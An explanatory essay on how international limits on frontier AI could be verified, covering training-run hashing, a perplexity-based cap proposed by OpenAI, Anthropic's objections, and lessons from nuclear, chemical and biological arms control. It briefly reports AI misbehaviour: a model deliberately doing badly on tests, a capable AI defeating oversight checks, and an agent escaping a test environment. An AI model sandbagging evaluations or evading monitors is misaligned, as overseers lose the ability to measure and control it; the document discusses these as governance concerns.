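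In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a hash of the model during training, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of the run. Inspectors might pick a stretch of the training at random and repeat it on a sealed computer that both governments trusted. They would see only whether the result matched the stored hash, so the training data would stay secret. But the two governments would have to trust the chips that made the hashes, and the method wouldn't detect training on chips they didn't know existed.

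Daley's main worry is that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. Better AI could find violations in less data but could also extract more secrets from the same data, so governments might share less. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no cap on what they build. This would reduce the danger of surprise, and perhaps the temptation to sabotage a project on suspicion. Daley acknowledges that it would appeal less to a country that expected a short lead to give it a permanent advantage.

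Researchers disagree about how close these methods are to being usable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They divide the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI couldn't defeat. That is a good reason to install them early, while the AI they monitor is too weak to tamper with them.

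### Limiting the capability itself

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Stuart Russell signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The one-sentence statement included no way to recognise a superintelligence before it was finished. The MIRI draft, published the following month, avoided this problem by limiting training instead, to a level well below that of the frontier models of the time.

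AI companies have since proposed limits of their own. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

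Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2.

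The idea of using perplexity to measure a model's intelligence came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published the company's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who finds it much better than counting computing power alone. Unlike a compute limit, perplexity reflects the improvement when a developer gets a better model out of the same chips.

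Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. His first objection is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards. He compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

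| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

The measure is also easy to manipulate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's point that a developer could, with almost no effort, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Making a model look worse than it is, as companies would want to do under a cap, is easier than making it look better, which is the usual aim of cheating on benchmarks. Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater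 risk of misaligned behaviour.

Kaplan would also measure the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters, but a company could understate its scores on them too, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. He therefore wants auditors inside the companies, with access to models that the public can't use. His objections are convincing even though he works for a competitor, because the table relies mostly on OpenAI's own loss figures.

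OpenAI's proposal also leaves out the parts that would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh. OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models because an agent escaped from a test environment in September. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November. But both companies made these decisions themselves and were free to reverse them.

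A limit on American companies alone would give Chinese companies time to catch up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that limits both countries. The two governments could discuss this in a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which they agreed in September to hold (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A slowdown might also be popular in the United States, where 64% of adults said in an October poll that AI was developing too fast (cited in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

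### Why inspection worked for some weapons

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are radioactive, and making them takes large plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it tries to detect the loss of that much before a country could turn it into a weapon. Its inspectors can still miss hidden sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities until the 1991 Gulf War.

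The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a different advantage. It banned a whole class of weapon, so one forbidden missile was enough to prove a violation. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could watch a chip factory in a similar way, but the chips leaving it would be legal, and a violation would depend on how their owners later used them.

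Chemical weapons are a closer parallel to AI because private companies use many of the same ingredients in ordinary products. Inspectors visit these companies' plants under rules that protect trade secrets, which is a useful precedent for inspecting data centres. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Syria was supposed to have given up its chemical weapons by 2014, but international investigators held it responsible for a 2017 sarin attack.

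The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectors. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, and it can grow a new stock from a single vial. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to break it. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

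Like biological weapons, drone software is hard to inspect because it is small, easy to copy and similar to software with peaceful uses. A large training run is easier to inspect, as plutonium production is, as long as it needs tens of thousands of scarce chips for months. But training may come to need fewer chips. If it became three times as efficient each year, a run that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 3,200 in two years, so inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller clusters.

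Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand inside the body, even without inspections. Armies lose little by obeying these bans. Ukraine and Russia would lose much more by giving up autonomous drones, so each would want far better evidence that the other had given them up too.
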